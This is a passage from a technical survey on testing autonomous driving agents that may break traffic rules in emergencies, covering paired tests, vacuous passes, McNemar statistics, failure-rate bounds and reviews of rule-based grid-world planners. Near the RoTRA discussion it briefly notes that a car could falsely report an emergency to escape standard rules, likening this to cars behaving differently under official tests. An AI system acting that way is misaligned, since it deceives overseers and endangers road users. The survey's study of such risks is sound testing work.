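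A logically correct formula can also define a violation in a debatable way. A rule about staying on the correct side of the road, for example, might apply to the whole car or only to its centre. Chang and colleagues compared these versions on a dataset in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. Their rulebook matched the human choices in 81% of cases when the rule applied to the whole car and 79% when it applied only to the centre, but the change altered which trajectory the rulebook ranked higher in 69 pairs. In the fallen-tree test, a car that squeezes past with two wheels over the line would break the rule only under the whole-car version.

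### Making sure the agent meets the trigger

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. If the bus never switches its signals on, every car satisfies the school-bus rule, including one that would have driven straight past. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. Dokhanchi and colleagues argue that there is no point in treating such a run as a useful test, and their method for finding one is simple. They replace the original formula with the statement that its trigger never occurs, here

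G(not (signals on and b)),

and check the run against that. If the run satisfies it, the tester discards the run or fixes the scenario. The check has to cover the right period. If the rule applies only to the first 40 seconds, signals that come on at second 45 don't count as a trigger.

This check misses a car that turns into a side road. If the signals were on and the car had room to stop, the trigger has occurred, but the car never had to choose between waiting and passing. The tester can therefore also require the car to come within, say, 50 m of the bus while the signals are on. A crash or breakdown on the way also leaves it unclear whether the car would have obeyed the rule, so *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a simulator benchmark for road signs, combines compliance with reaching the destination.

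Vacuous passes are most harmful when they affect only one run of a pair. Suppose the car starts 300 m from the stopping point and the school bus's signals come on after 15 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car has covered 208 m by then, so it has 92 m left and must stop. With a sick passenger, the same car might drive at 75 km/h and be 12 m past the stopping point when the signals come on, so it would pass the school-bus test because it was speeding.

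One solution is to switch the signals on when the car is a fixed distance away. At 90 m, the car has room to stop in both runs, since braking at 3.5 metres per second squared takes about 28 m from 50 km/h and 62 m from 75 km/h. However, the bus then acts at a different time in each run, while any traffic that follows a clock keeps the same timing, so the two scenes no longer match. It is cleaner to start both runs 90 m behind the bus at the same speed, with the signals just coming on and the agent already informed of the emergency. Testing whether an urgent trip makes the car speed then needs a separate pair with its own rule.

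### Adding the emergency and nothing else

The agent has to learn about the emergency from some cue, such as a message, a siren or an object in the road. The cue may also change other things, most obviously the agent's speed, and any of them could explain a difference between the runs. If a tester expresses urgency as a deadline, the agent may drive faster, brake too late and slide past the bus even though it tried to stop. A third run at the higher speed without the emergency would show whether speed alone produces the failure.

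The two scenarios should have the same destination for a similar reason. A planner driving to a hospital may take a different road from one driving to an office, and never encounter the bus. Both passengers should be going to the hospital, one with chest pains and the other to start a shift.

Conditions that affect visibility have to match in both scenarios because they can change the correct behaviour by themselves. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists relations that a driving system should satisfy, including that a car should slow down when day changes to night or sunshine changes to rain. The emergency itself can also block the view, for instance when the branches of a fallen tree hide a pedestrian.

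For an agent based on a language model, the cue is often an extra sentence in the prompt. That sentence makes the prompt longer and moves the description of the bus further from the end, either of which might affect the answer. A better ordinary prompt has a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place, such as one about the passenger's lunch plans. If the cue is an instruction, such as "get to the hospital as fast as possible", rather than a fact, such as "The passenger has chest pains", an agent that passes the bus may simply be doing what the user told it to. Repeating the pair with several wordings shows whether the result depends on one phrase.

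The same idea works outside prompts. An ambulance behind the car takes up road space as well as signalling other vehicles to give way, so the ordinary run could use a van of the same size in the same position, without a siren. For the fallen tree, the ordinary run could place the tree on the verge. If the car still crosses the solid line, it is reacting to the sight of a tree and not to a blocked lane.

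Even with good controls, a failure in the emergency run may come from poor perception. Flashing lights might stop the car's software from recognising the bus, in which case it never got as far as applying the rule. Driving software usually has separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. To find which one caused a violation, Wan and colleagues replace one component at a time with an idealised substitute that produces the correct output, and run the scene again in a simulator. If the violation disappears when perception is replaced, perception caused it. On their benchmark of real bugs, the method found the right component every time. It wouldn't work on a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because such a network has no separate components to replace.

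### Stating the expected answer

A pair's score depends on whether the car kept the rule, on the type of pair, and, if the right answer changes between the two scenarios, on whether the emergency requires the car to depart from the rule or only permits it. An oracle that checks only whether the car kept the rule therefore can't score a pair by itself.

| Kept the rule in the ordinary run | Kept the rule in the emergency run | Same-answer pair | Changed-answer pair, departure required | Changed-answer pair, departure permitted |
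|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Yes | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The bottom row shows the main reason to score both runs together. A car that ignores solid lines will also cross one for an ambulance, so its behavior would look correct if only the emergency run were scored.

"Departed from the rule" is also too loose a criterion for passing the emergency run. A car that crosses the line for an ambulance and hits a cyclist has departed from the rule, and so has one that stays on the wrong side for the next kilometre, but neither should pass. The expected answer for the emergency run therefore needs its own formula. For the fallen tree, the formula could require the car to eventually get past the tree, always keep a safe distance from oncoming traffic, and return to its lane within a set number of seconds.

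*Mind the Gaps* (2025) separates the two judgements. A monitor records possible violations, and a validator works out which actions were lawful in the circumstances and compares them with what the vehicle did. This division suits paired tests because the monitor can stay the same in both runs, while the validator handles all the disputed judgements about emergencies. In the paper's example, an ordinary car and an ambulance both face a red light at a junction, and only the ambulance may go through it. The example changes the type of vehicle but not the situation, so it tests whether a program applies the exemption to the right vehicle.

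### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is a general software engineering method for testing a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. Chen and colleagues first proposed it in 1998, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). It helps when testers can't determine the correct output for a given input but know how two outputs should be related. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that a sine program gives the same answer for 0.7 and π − 0.7. If the answers differ, the program has a bug.

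*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to derive such relations from traffic rules. It puts 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California into a "Given, When, Then" form. For example, given that the car is approaching an intersection, when a red light appears at the roadside, then the car should slow down. The source case is the scene without the light, and the follow-up case adds it.

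The expected relation between the two outputs is that they match in a same-answer pair and differ in a particular way in a changed-answer pair. For example, a passenger's chest pains should not change where the car stops. Paired tests also check each run against the traffic rule, because a car can satisfy the relation and still break the rule. A car that drives past the school bus in both runs satisfies "no change". In the red-light example, a car that slows from 50 to 45 km/h and then runs the light has slowed down, but the California rule requires it to stop.

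Liang and colleagues started with recorded drives, 217 from Germany and 167 from California, and used image-generation software to add an object or change the weather. A video model then turned each edited picture into a short sequence. Such software can easily alter other details too, so one of their research questions was whether the follow-up scenes still matched the originals. They accept that the results may not be fully realistic, but argue that a failure to slow down for an added pedestrian is still a valid safety concern. In a paired test, such a failure is enough to identify a suspicious case, which the tester should then reproduce in a simulator where only the pedestrian differs.

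### Comparing results over many pairs

A single pair can mislead if the agent's behaviour is partly random. For example, if a car waits for the bus 90% of the time, whether or not there is an emergency, its two runs will differ in about 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even though the emergency has no effect. A tester therefore needs to run many pairs and check whether the car waits more often in one condition than in the other.

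Take an invented example of 50 same-answer pairs, each in a different scene.

| | Complied in the emergency | Broke the rule in the emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complied in normal conditions** | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| **Broke the rule in normal conditions** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 42 | 8 | 50 |

The agent complied in 48 of the 50 normal runs, or 96%, and in 42 of the emergency runs, or 84%. McNemar's test is the usual way to judge whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 42 pairs in which both runs had the same result, because they carry no information about the effect of the emergency. That leaves the 8 discordant pairs, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other. If the emergency made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance that 8 tosses produce at most one head is

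(1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 9/256 ≈ 0.035.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.07. This is above the common threshold of 0.05, so the tester can't rule out chance.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study with the same split. Of 21 children who had a stem cell transplant, 7 had overreactive airways only after it and 1 had them only before. They consider the exact test too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, here 8/256, from the exact p-value and gives p ≈ 0.039. They compared the methods in 9,595 combinations of sample size and probabilities where there was no real difference, using a threshold of 5%. The false alarm rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test, and the mid-p test's rate never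 exceeded 5%.

The p-value for the same data can therefore be above or below 0.05 depending on the version of the test, so the tester should choose a version before seeing any results. The size of the effect is also more useful to report than the p-value. Compliance drops by 12 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 23 points, so the emergency might hardly matter or might cause violations in nearly a quarter of runs.

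More pairs would narrow this down. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that, averaged over a range of conditions, the mid-p test needed about 43 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 25 points, and about 104 for a difference of 15. They warn against using these averages to plan a particular study, but based on them, 50 pairs seems too few to detect a difference of 12 points.

The two percentages alone are not enough to run the test. Compliance of 96% and 84% could also come from 42 pairs that comply in both runs, 6 that comply only in normal conditions and 2 that comply in neither. With all 6 discordant pairs differing in the same direction, the exact test would give p = 2/2⁶, or about 0.03. Studies should therefore publish all four counts. They should also report same-answer and changed-answer pairs in separate tables, because compliance in only the normal run is a failure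 in a same-answer pair but the ideal result in many changed-answer pairs.

### When no run fails

Suppose instead that the agent passes every test. This doesn't show that it never fails, but it does limit how often it can fail. The calculation behind the 275 million miles in the first section also works for n independent runs. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

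p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 50 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 6%, and it takes 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%. These limits come from the approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers often use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. With 10 runs, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. The same guide tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was. For a driving test, this means checking for vacuous passes, in which the trigger never occurred. If 120 of 300 clean runs were vacuous, n is 180 and the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%.

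The limit applies to the set of runs as a whole, so the failure rate could be higher in one part of it. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages and sexes. If the 300 runs cover ten kinds of scene equally, each kind has only 30 runs, and its failure rate could be as high as 10%.

All this assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the situations the tester wants to know about, which hand-picked scenes are not. Fifty hand-picked school-bus scenes may all have good light, a straight road and a bus in plain view, in which case 50 passes give no limit on the failure rate at dusk on a bend. To find what a collection leaves out, Schallau and colleagues describe scenes by features that are either present or absent, so that three independent features give 2³ = 8 classes, and then count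 how many classes the recordings contain. A single recording covers one class in eight, or 12.5%. Even full coverage would not make the sample random, but checking coverage would show that the collection had no scenes on a bend.

A tester can get a valid limit by drawing scenes at random from stated ranges. Chang and colleagues write their scenarios in Scenic, a language that allows this for quantities such as vehicle speeds. The limit then holds for scenes drawn from those ranges, and for real roads only to the extent that the ranges and their probabilities resemble real driving conditions.

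Searching for failures biases the result the other way. Chang and colleagues ran a search that used the outcome of each simulation to choose the next, and a simple rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of the samples from everyday scenes without pedestrians. This figure shows that the search is good at finding violations, but it is not an estimate of how often the planner would break a rule in ordinary traffic.

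Repeating a run adds nothing if the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, because the same scene always has the same outcome. Three hundred identical passes then count as one observation, and with n = 1 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate. If the agent is partly random, repeats are useful for measuring how reliably it handles that one scene. Five scenes run ten times each should still count as five observations, not 50, in both McNemar's test and the 3/n limit.

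## Grid-world experiments with rule-based planners

Grid worlds suit paired tests because the two scenarios can differ in exactly one fact and nothing happens at random. Tummala and Inclezan ran the most detailed emergency experiments of this kind. Their penalty points for speeding and for passing a school bus appeared in the first section.

Their framework began as a short research plan, *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming* (Tummala, 2023). Tummala proposed that an agent should choose the plan with the fewest penalty points unless it has an emergency goal, such as saving a life. The self-driving car in that paper had only two general rules, to obey traffic law and to put safety first, and there were no experiments. A preliminary version of the framework appeared in *Policies, Penalties, and Autonomous Agents* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025), and the full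 version followed in December 2025.

### The street map and its rules

Tummala and Inclezan call their test environment the Traffic Norms Domain. It has the fourteen locations from the first section, plus traffic lights and "Stop" and "Do not enter" signs. The car takes one action per time step and is subject to eleven policy statements.

| No. | Statement | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the limit is under 55 mph, do not exceed it by more than 5 mph | 1 if less than 10 mph over, 2 if 10 to 19 over, 3 if 20 or more over |
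| 2 | Where the limit is 55 mph or higher, do not exceed it by more than 10 mph | 2 if 10 to 19 mph over, 3 if 20 or more over |
| 3 | Do not enter a road marked "Do not enter" | 3 |
| 4 | Do not roll past a stop sign | 2 |
| 5 | Do not move when a school bus has stopped | 3, later 50 |
| 6 | Stop when pedestrians are crossing | 3, later 50 |
| 7 | The car may go through an intersection when the light turns green | None |
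| 8 | The car may drive on a yellow light | None |
| 9 | Do not cross an intersection on red | 3 |
| 10 | Statement 1 overrides 7 and 8 | None |
| 11 | Statement 2 overrides 7 and 8 | None |

The last two statements prevent a green light from permitting the car to drive at any speed. The speed rules and the two permissions are defeasible, which means they can have exceptions, and the other rules are strict. No other statement can override a strict rule, but the term is slightly misleading because the planner can still break the rule and incur the penalty points.

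Tummala and Inclezan chose the points to illustrate the method, and want experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set them in practice.

The only emergencies in this domain are urgent trips. There are no ambulances, fallen trees or other moving cars, so the experiments can't test whether the planner would cross a solid line when it should.

### How the planner chooses

The planner uses answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what a solution looks like and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for one. For a Sudoku, for example, the programmer states that every cell holds one digit and that no digit repeats in a row, column or box, and the solver fills in the grid. For a driving problem, the program lists the streets, the starting point, the destination, and where and when pedestrians will cross. Each solution, or "answer set", is a plan with an action for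 every time step.

A traffic rule looks like this:

obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)

It requires the car to stop at any location L where pedestrians are crossing. Other lines add penalty points when a plan includes a forbidden action or leaves out a required one. If one action breaks two rules, the plan gets the penalty points for both.

Many plans may reach the destination, so the solver compares their total penalty points and total time. A drive between two connected locations takes 5 time units at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, and 15 units at 35 mph or less. A stop takes 2 units. In non-emergency mode, the solver chooses the plan with the fewest points and breaks ties by time, while in emergency mode it chooses the fastest plan and breaks ties by points.

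The car's controller selects the mode by adding one fact to the program, either "emergency" or "non_emergency". Nothing else has to change, so the two modes can be compared cleanly. However, the "emergency" fact only makes the planner put time first. It contains no information about a passenger or an illness, so the experiments can't show whether the agent would recognise a medical emergency or how urgent it would judge one to be. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) also leaves this judgement to a human controller, who sets how closely the agent follows the rules and can change the setting later, for example during a rescue.

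*Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Harders and Inclezan, 2023) introduced the idea of modes. Besides the Safe and Risky modes described in the first section, it has a Normal mode, which looks for the shortest plan that breaks no rule. The framework measures a plan's length by the number of actions, regardless of how long each one takes. Tummala and Inclezan found that Normal mode could therefore make a car drive at 5 mph on a 25 mph road, since a slow drive and a fast one both count as one action. The car would still pass any test of whether it obeys the speed limit.

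Risky mode has a different problem in that it rates three four-action plans from location 6 to location 1 as equally good. In the first, the agent drives past people crossing the street. In the second, it enters a "Do not enter" road and later drives at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. The third follows the same route, but the agent keeps to 45 mph in that zone. Penalty points at least distinguish the last two plans, because the second gets 3 more points than the third.

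*A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, 2024) lets the controller build new modes by ranking measurements such as plan length and the percentage of actions that the policy explicitly permits. In one example, an agent must get from one room to another. A four-step route consists entirely of permitted actions, while a two-step route includes an action that the policy neither permits nor forbids. The agent takes the longer route if the percentage of permitted actions is ranked first, and the shorter route if plan length is. Tummala and Inclezan's two modes similarly rank time and penalties in opposite orders.

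### The trip from location 6 to location 10

Tummala and Inclezan work through one trip in both modes. The car starts at location 6 and has to reach location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and a school bus stands between locations 14 and 13 at time step 3, where the first step is step 0. This is the emergency plan:

| Step | Action | Speed limit | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
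| 0 | Drive from 6 to 8 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 3 for the sign, 3 for speeding | 10 |
| 1 | Drive from 8 to 7 at 85 mph | 45 mph | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Drive from 7 to 9 at 45 mph | 15 mph | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | Drive from 9 to 10 at 85 mph | 25 mph | 3 | 5 |
| | **Total** | | **15** | **30** |

The non-emergency plan takes a different route:

| Step | Action | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive from 6 to 11 at 15 mph | 0 | 15 |
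| 1 | Drive from 11 to 12 at 65 mph | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Drive from 12 to 14 at 15 mph | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | Stop at 14 for the school bus | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Drive from 14 to 13 at 25 mph | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | Drive from 13 to 10 at 15 mph | 0 | 15 |
| | **Total** | **0** | **67** |

The emergency plan has no penalty for passing a school bus only because the car never goes near one. When the bus is standing between 14 and 13, the car is driving from 9 to 10. The pair therefore doesn't test whether the car would still wait for a bus in an emergency. The bus probably doesn't influence the route either, because the emergency route has four drives and the other has five. A test of waiting would need the bus to be on a street that the emergency plan uses, such as the one from 9 to 10.

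The pair shows that the emergency mode drops the speed limits and the "Do not enter" rule. Dropping either would be hard to justify under the law described earlier. The car drives at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone on a road it should not enter, and it meets no oncoming traffic only because the domain has no other moving cars.

The timing of the bus is also peculiar because the bus stops at step 3, and steps count actions rather than time. The car reaches step 3 after 25 time units in the emergency plan and after 35 in the other. This avoids the problem of a fast car passing before the bus stops, which affected the paired tests in the previous section, but only because driving faster has no effect on what the car encounters.

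The published penalties and driving times don't quite explain the emergency plan. Driving at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone carries a penalty of 3 points and takes 10 units of time, while driving at 85 mph would carry the same penalty and take only 5. Four drives at 85 mph would cut the total time from 30 to 20 with the same 15 points. Tummala and Inclezan state that the program always finds the optimal plan if the policy is consistent and unambiguous, so something is missing from the description. Another of their emergency plans has the agent drive at 45 mph on a 15 mph street and 85 mph on a faster one, which suggests that the program may limit speeds on the slowest streets. The bus result doesn't depend on this, but the reason would matter to anyone who reuses the domain.

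### Stopping for pedestrians

Scenario 5 is a better test of whether the car yields. The car starts at location 6 and has to reach location 4, and pedestrians are crossing at location 5 at step 1. In emergency mode, the planner drives from 6 to 5 at 85 mph, stops at 5 for one step, and then drives to 4 at 45 mph. Harders and Inclezan's planner in Risky mode drives to 5 at 65 mph and continues to 4 at 15 mph without stopping.

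The plan that stops takes three actions and 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 time units, while the Risky plan takes two actions and 5 + 15 = 20 time units. The Risky plan endangers the pedestrians and is slower because Risky mode minimises the number of actions, regardless of speed.

The non-emergency plan for Scenario 5 also has three actions. Tummala and Inclezan don't print it, but it is presumably the same sequence (drive, stop, drive) at legal speeds. If so, the planner passes a same-answer pair on the pedestrian rule.

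### Why the car yields in an emergency

The original penalty for driving past pedestrians was 3 points, the same as for speeding by 20 mph. Tummala and Inclezan consider this too low for rules that protect lives. They suggest raising the penalty for the pedestrian and school-bus rules to a high value such as 50, and adding a hard constraint that rejects any plan with a penalty of that size.

The constraint matters much more than the 50 points. Suppose the planner in Scenario 5 could either stop or drive the same route at the same speeds without stopping. Both plans incur 6 points for speeding, and the second incurs another 50.

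| Plan | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for the pedestrians | 17 | 6 |
| Drive on without stopping | 15 | 56 |

In emergency mode the solver compares times first. Without the hard constraint, it would drive on, because 15 is less than 17. Penalty points only break ties, so even a penalty of 5,000 would make no difference. The hard constraint works because it removes the second plan before the comparison starts. The number 50 is just a label for the rules that the constraint protects.

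If a planner added time and points into one score and chose the lowest total, a large penalty would make the car stop, since stopping would score 23 and driving on 71. With a penalty of 3 points, the car would still stop, but only just, because stopping would score 17 + 6 = 23 and driving on 15 + 9 = 24. If the car had to stop a second time for the same people, stopping would score 25, so it would drive on. A combined score would therefore make the pedestrians' safety depend on how long they took to cross.

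If every possible plan breaks a protected rule, a hard constraint leaves the solver with no solution and the car with no plan. For cases like the trolley problem, Tummala and Inclezan offer a softer version that gives minimising the points from protected rules priority over time. In Scenario 5, this would give the same result as the hard constraint because a plan without such points exists. If there were no such plan, the solver would choose the one with the fewest points from protected rules.

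The result in Scenario 5 follows from a line that Tummala and Inclezan wrote into the program. Running the scenario checks that the line works as they intended, but does not reveal a previously unknown tendency in the planner to protect people.

Checking the program is still useful, because logic programs are easy to get wrong. Tummala and Inclezan describe a mode for trips with a deadline. Among the plans that arrive in time, it looks for the one with the fewest points. In the printed rule, they misspell the name of the total time as "culumative_time". A program with that typo would ignore the deadline, because no fact would match the misspelt name. One test with a tight deadline would expose the mistake.

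This deadline mode seems better suited to urgent trips than the emergency mode. If the passenger on the trip from 6 to 10 had to arrive within 70 time units, the deadline mode would take the legal route, arriving in 67 and breaking no rules. The emergency mode would still collect 15 points to arrive in 30. Their reported experiments compare only the emergency and non-emergency modes.

The hard constraint also covers only two of the rules. Running a red light still carries a 3-point penalty, although it can kill someone just as easily as driving past a school bus can. In emergency mode, the planner runs red lights whenever this saves time. A designer could add that rule to the hard constraint, but the program can't identify on its own which rules prevent harm to people.

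### Braking from 85 mph

In Scenario 5, the car arrives at the crossing at 85 mph and is stationary at the next step. A real car needs to slow down first. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 85 mph, v is about 38 metres per second, and hard braking on a dry road might give a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The distance is then

38² / (2 × 7) ≈ 103 m.

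At the 25 mph limit on that street, the same car would need about 9 m to stop. It would hit the pedestrians unless it braked early enough to stop before the crossing, but braking would lower its average speed, so the trip would take longer than the 17 time units in the plan.

The scoring in this scenario does not favor lower illegal speeds. Any speed above 55 mph takes 5 time units, and any speed 20 mph or more over the limit incurs a 3-point penalty, so the planner gets the same score whether the car approaches the pedestrians at 65 mph or 85 mph.

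The car also has advance information that people will be crossing at step 1, so its plan includes the stop from the start.

### Results from the 13 scenarios

Tummala and Inclezan ran 13 scenarios on the street map. Their results give the running time and plan length for each, but not the number of violations, so it isn't possible to calculate a compliance rate or fill in the two-by-two table from the previous section. The plan lengths are as follows:

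| Scenario | Non-emergency mode | Emergency mode | Earlier planner, Risky mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 7, 9 and 13 | 2, 4, 3, 3 and 6 | Same | Same |

The new planner's two modes produce plans of different lengths in only 2 of the 13 scenarios. Scenario 1 is probably the trip from 6 to 10, since no other scenario has plans of six and four actions. In the other 11 scenarios, the two modes' plans are equally long but might still differ in speed or even route.

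The comparison with Risky mode is more informative. Risky plans are shorter than emergency plans in six scenarios, which Tummala and Inclezan attribute to the emergency mode's stops for pedestrians and school buses. That is plausible, particularly in the five scenarios where the difference is one action. But an extra action could also be part of a detour, and they print both plans only for Scenario 5.

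The second test environment, a building with nine rooms, locked doors, and hazards such as fires, provides some support for the idea that the hard constraint against harm explains the longer plans on the street map. The paper describes no such constraint for the building, and emergency mode produces plans of exactly the same length as Risky mode in all 14 scenarios there. A more direct test would be to remove the constraint from the street map and rerun its 13 scenarios.

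Suppose that the emergency mode did yield correctly in all 13 scenarios. The zero-failure bound from the previous section then gives an upper limit on its failure rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

at 95% confidence. Even this is generous. The trip from 6 to 10 contains a school bus that the emergency car never meets, and there may be other vacuous passes. If only the 6 scenarios in which Risky mode had a shorter plan tested yielding, the limit would rise to 39%. The scenarios aren't a random sample either. Tummala and Inclezan designed them by hand, and the later ones contain more obstacles than the earlier ones.

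They ran each scenario ten times, but only to average the running time, so the repeats don't add to the 13.

For a planner like this, a proof would be more convincing than testing more scenarios. Every plan the solver returns satisfies the constraint, so a proof that the constraint covers every way of driving past pedestrians would apply to every scenario on the map. Neither the proof nor more scenarios on the same map would show whether the map and its rules describe real streets well enough.

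Running time may be another obstacle to using the planner in a car. The planner took about 4 to 5 seconds in most of the first ten scenarios, which had six speeds to choose from, and 13 to 19 seconds in the last three, which had eleven. Tummala and Inclezan later reduced these times to about 3 seconds and 5 to 6 seconds, respectively, by ignoring rules about actions that the car can't physically take. This is fast enough to plan a route before setting off, but too slow to respond to a pedestrian, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 m in 3 seconds.

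### A driving test from 2022

Three years earlier, in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) had given simulated cars a small driving test in a grid world. Their system, RoTRA, advises a car on the Highway Code but leaves the driving decisions to the car's own software. They analysed all 307 rules in the Code, left out those that don't apply to automated cars, and split some of the others, producing 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog.

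The car sends RoTRA a context, a list of beliefs and a list of intentions. For example, one belief might be that the light is red, and one intention might be to approach it. RoTRA returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. One query about a red light took about a thousandth of a second, because RoTRA only looks up the rules for the current moment and doesn't search for a route.

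Collenette and colleagues compared two agents in three situations: passing a traffic light, overtaking a slow vehicle, and turning right across oncoming traffic. The "Reactive" agent follows all the advice, while the "Morally Bankrupt" agent follows only the "must" actions and otherwise tries to finish as quickly as possible.

| Situation | Reactive | Morally Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
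| Overtaking | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn | Waits for traffic to pass | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

Collenette and colleagues would pass the Reactive agent and fail the Morally Bankrupt one, which they describe as strictly speaking legal but inconsiderate and unsafe. But the Morally Bankrupt agent breaks their own rules. RoTRA's "must" actions include driving with care and with consideration for others, and they acknowledge that turning in front of oncoming traffic violates both. The agent broke these rules because nobody had written them in a form it could act on. An oracle that checked only the precise "must" rules would also have missed these violations and passed the agent.

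This experiment changes the agent but not the situation, so it isn't a paired test. RoTRA could support one because each rule has either a "standard" or an "emergency" context, but Collenette and colleagues don't report any emergency runs. A rule applies only if its context matches the one the car reports, so when a car reports an emergency, RoTRA returns no rules with a standard context. Unless the red-light rule also has an emergency version, even the obedient Reactive agent will receive no advice to stop at a red light.

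Collenette and colleagues designed it this way because they took most of the Highway Code not to apply in emergencies. That reading is too broad for a private car on an urgent trip, which has no exemption from British speed limits. Keeping the standard rules in force and listing each exception would be safer. Repeating the three situations with the context set to "emergency" would show how much of the Code no longer applies to the agents.

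They also assume that the car reports its situation truthfully, and mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. A car could exploit RoTRA more simply, by falsely reporting an emergency to avoid following the standard rules.

### Letting the car justify a violation

*A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) builds on the monitor and validator of *Mind the Gaps*. It gives the car a "justification", such as rushing a patient to hospital, which makes the car more likely to break rules. Roadside cameras detect some of the violations. The validator, which acts as a police officer or judge, then considers the car's reasons and decides whether to penalize it.

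The car has a limited supply of penalty points to spend, which they call tokens. In their code, it can break a rule only if it has enough tokens to pay the penalty. Each violation also lowers a number B that represents its willingness to take risks:

new B = B − (P/T) × B,

where P is the penalty and T is the number of tokens before the violation. Suppose a car starts with 12 tokens and a B of 0.8, and each violation costs 3 tokens. After one violation it has 9 tokens, and B is 0.8 − (3/12) × 0.8 = 0.6. After the second, third and fourth, B falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

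This would complicate a paired test. If the tester ran the ordinary scenario first and the car broke a rule in it, the car would start the emergency scenario with fewer tokens and drive more cautiously. The tester would have to restore the tokens and B before every run to avoid mistaking an effect of the run order for an effect of the emergency.

The framework also needs a stricter definition of a good reason to break a rule. In one of its sample rules, any justification creates an exception to the duty to stop at a stop sign, so a passenger who is late for work would count as much as one with chest pains. The validator could penalise the car only after it had driven through the junction.

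For safety, the car keeps to the rules when it detects a road user it might hit, and is more flexible when it detects nobody. This precaution is sensible on an empty road with a clear view, but poor at a school bus, where drivers have to stop partly because a child may step out from behind the bus. A car that detects no children could treat passing as safe, especially on an urgent trip.

Sartor and Wyner describe the decision mechanism as a proof of concept. They have connected the system to NetLogo, a simulator for many interacting agents, and to the driving simulator CARLA, but they report no experimental results and leave measuring its behaviour to future work. A first experiment could run the school-bus pair with the child hidden behind the bus and then with the child in plain view.

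## Experiments with agents that learn or infer when to break a rule

Tummala and Inclezan's planner is given the emergency as an input. On a real road, a car has to infer the emergency from a siren, an obstruction or a passenger's words, and then decide which rule to break. In several small experiments, the agent does part of this itself, although the designers still supply much of the answer.

### Hearing a siren

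Constant and colleagues model the solid-line scenario with four locations: the start, a decision point, the line itself and a target position in the right-hand lane. At each of ten steps, the car stays put or steers to the next location. It can't directly observe whether there is an emergency, so it estimates the probability of one and updates that estimate according to whether it detects a siren.

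The car uses active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. Its preference for reaching the target lane is mild in normal conditions and much stronger in an emergency. In both conditions, it also strongly prefers not to hear other drivers honk, which they do whenever it crosses a solid line. The preference for avoiding honking is stronger than the preference for reaching the target lane in normal conditions, but weaker in an emergency.

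The car starts with a 12.5% probability that there is an emergency. It hears a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. After one siren, Bayes' rule gives

(0.125 × 0.875) / (0.125 × 0.875 + 0.875 × 0.125) = 0.5.

A second siren raises the probability of an emergency to 87.5%, provided the context hasn't changed. The starting probability is much higher than on a real road. If it were 1 in 10,000, the car would need to detect five sirens in a row, with independent errors, before an emergency became more likely than not.

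Constant and colleagues ran seven conditions:

| Condition | Centre line | Emergency | What the car did | Confidence in its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid | No | Drove to the decision point and stayed there | Low |
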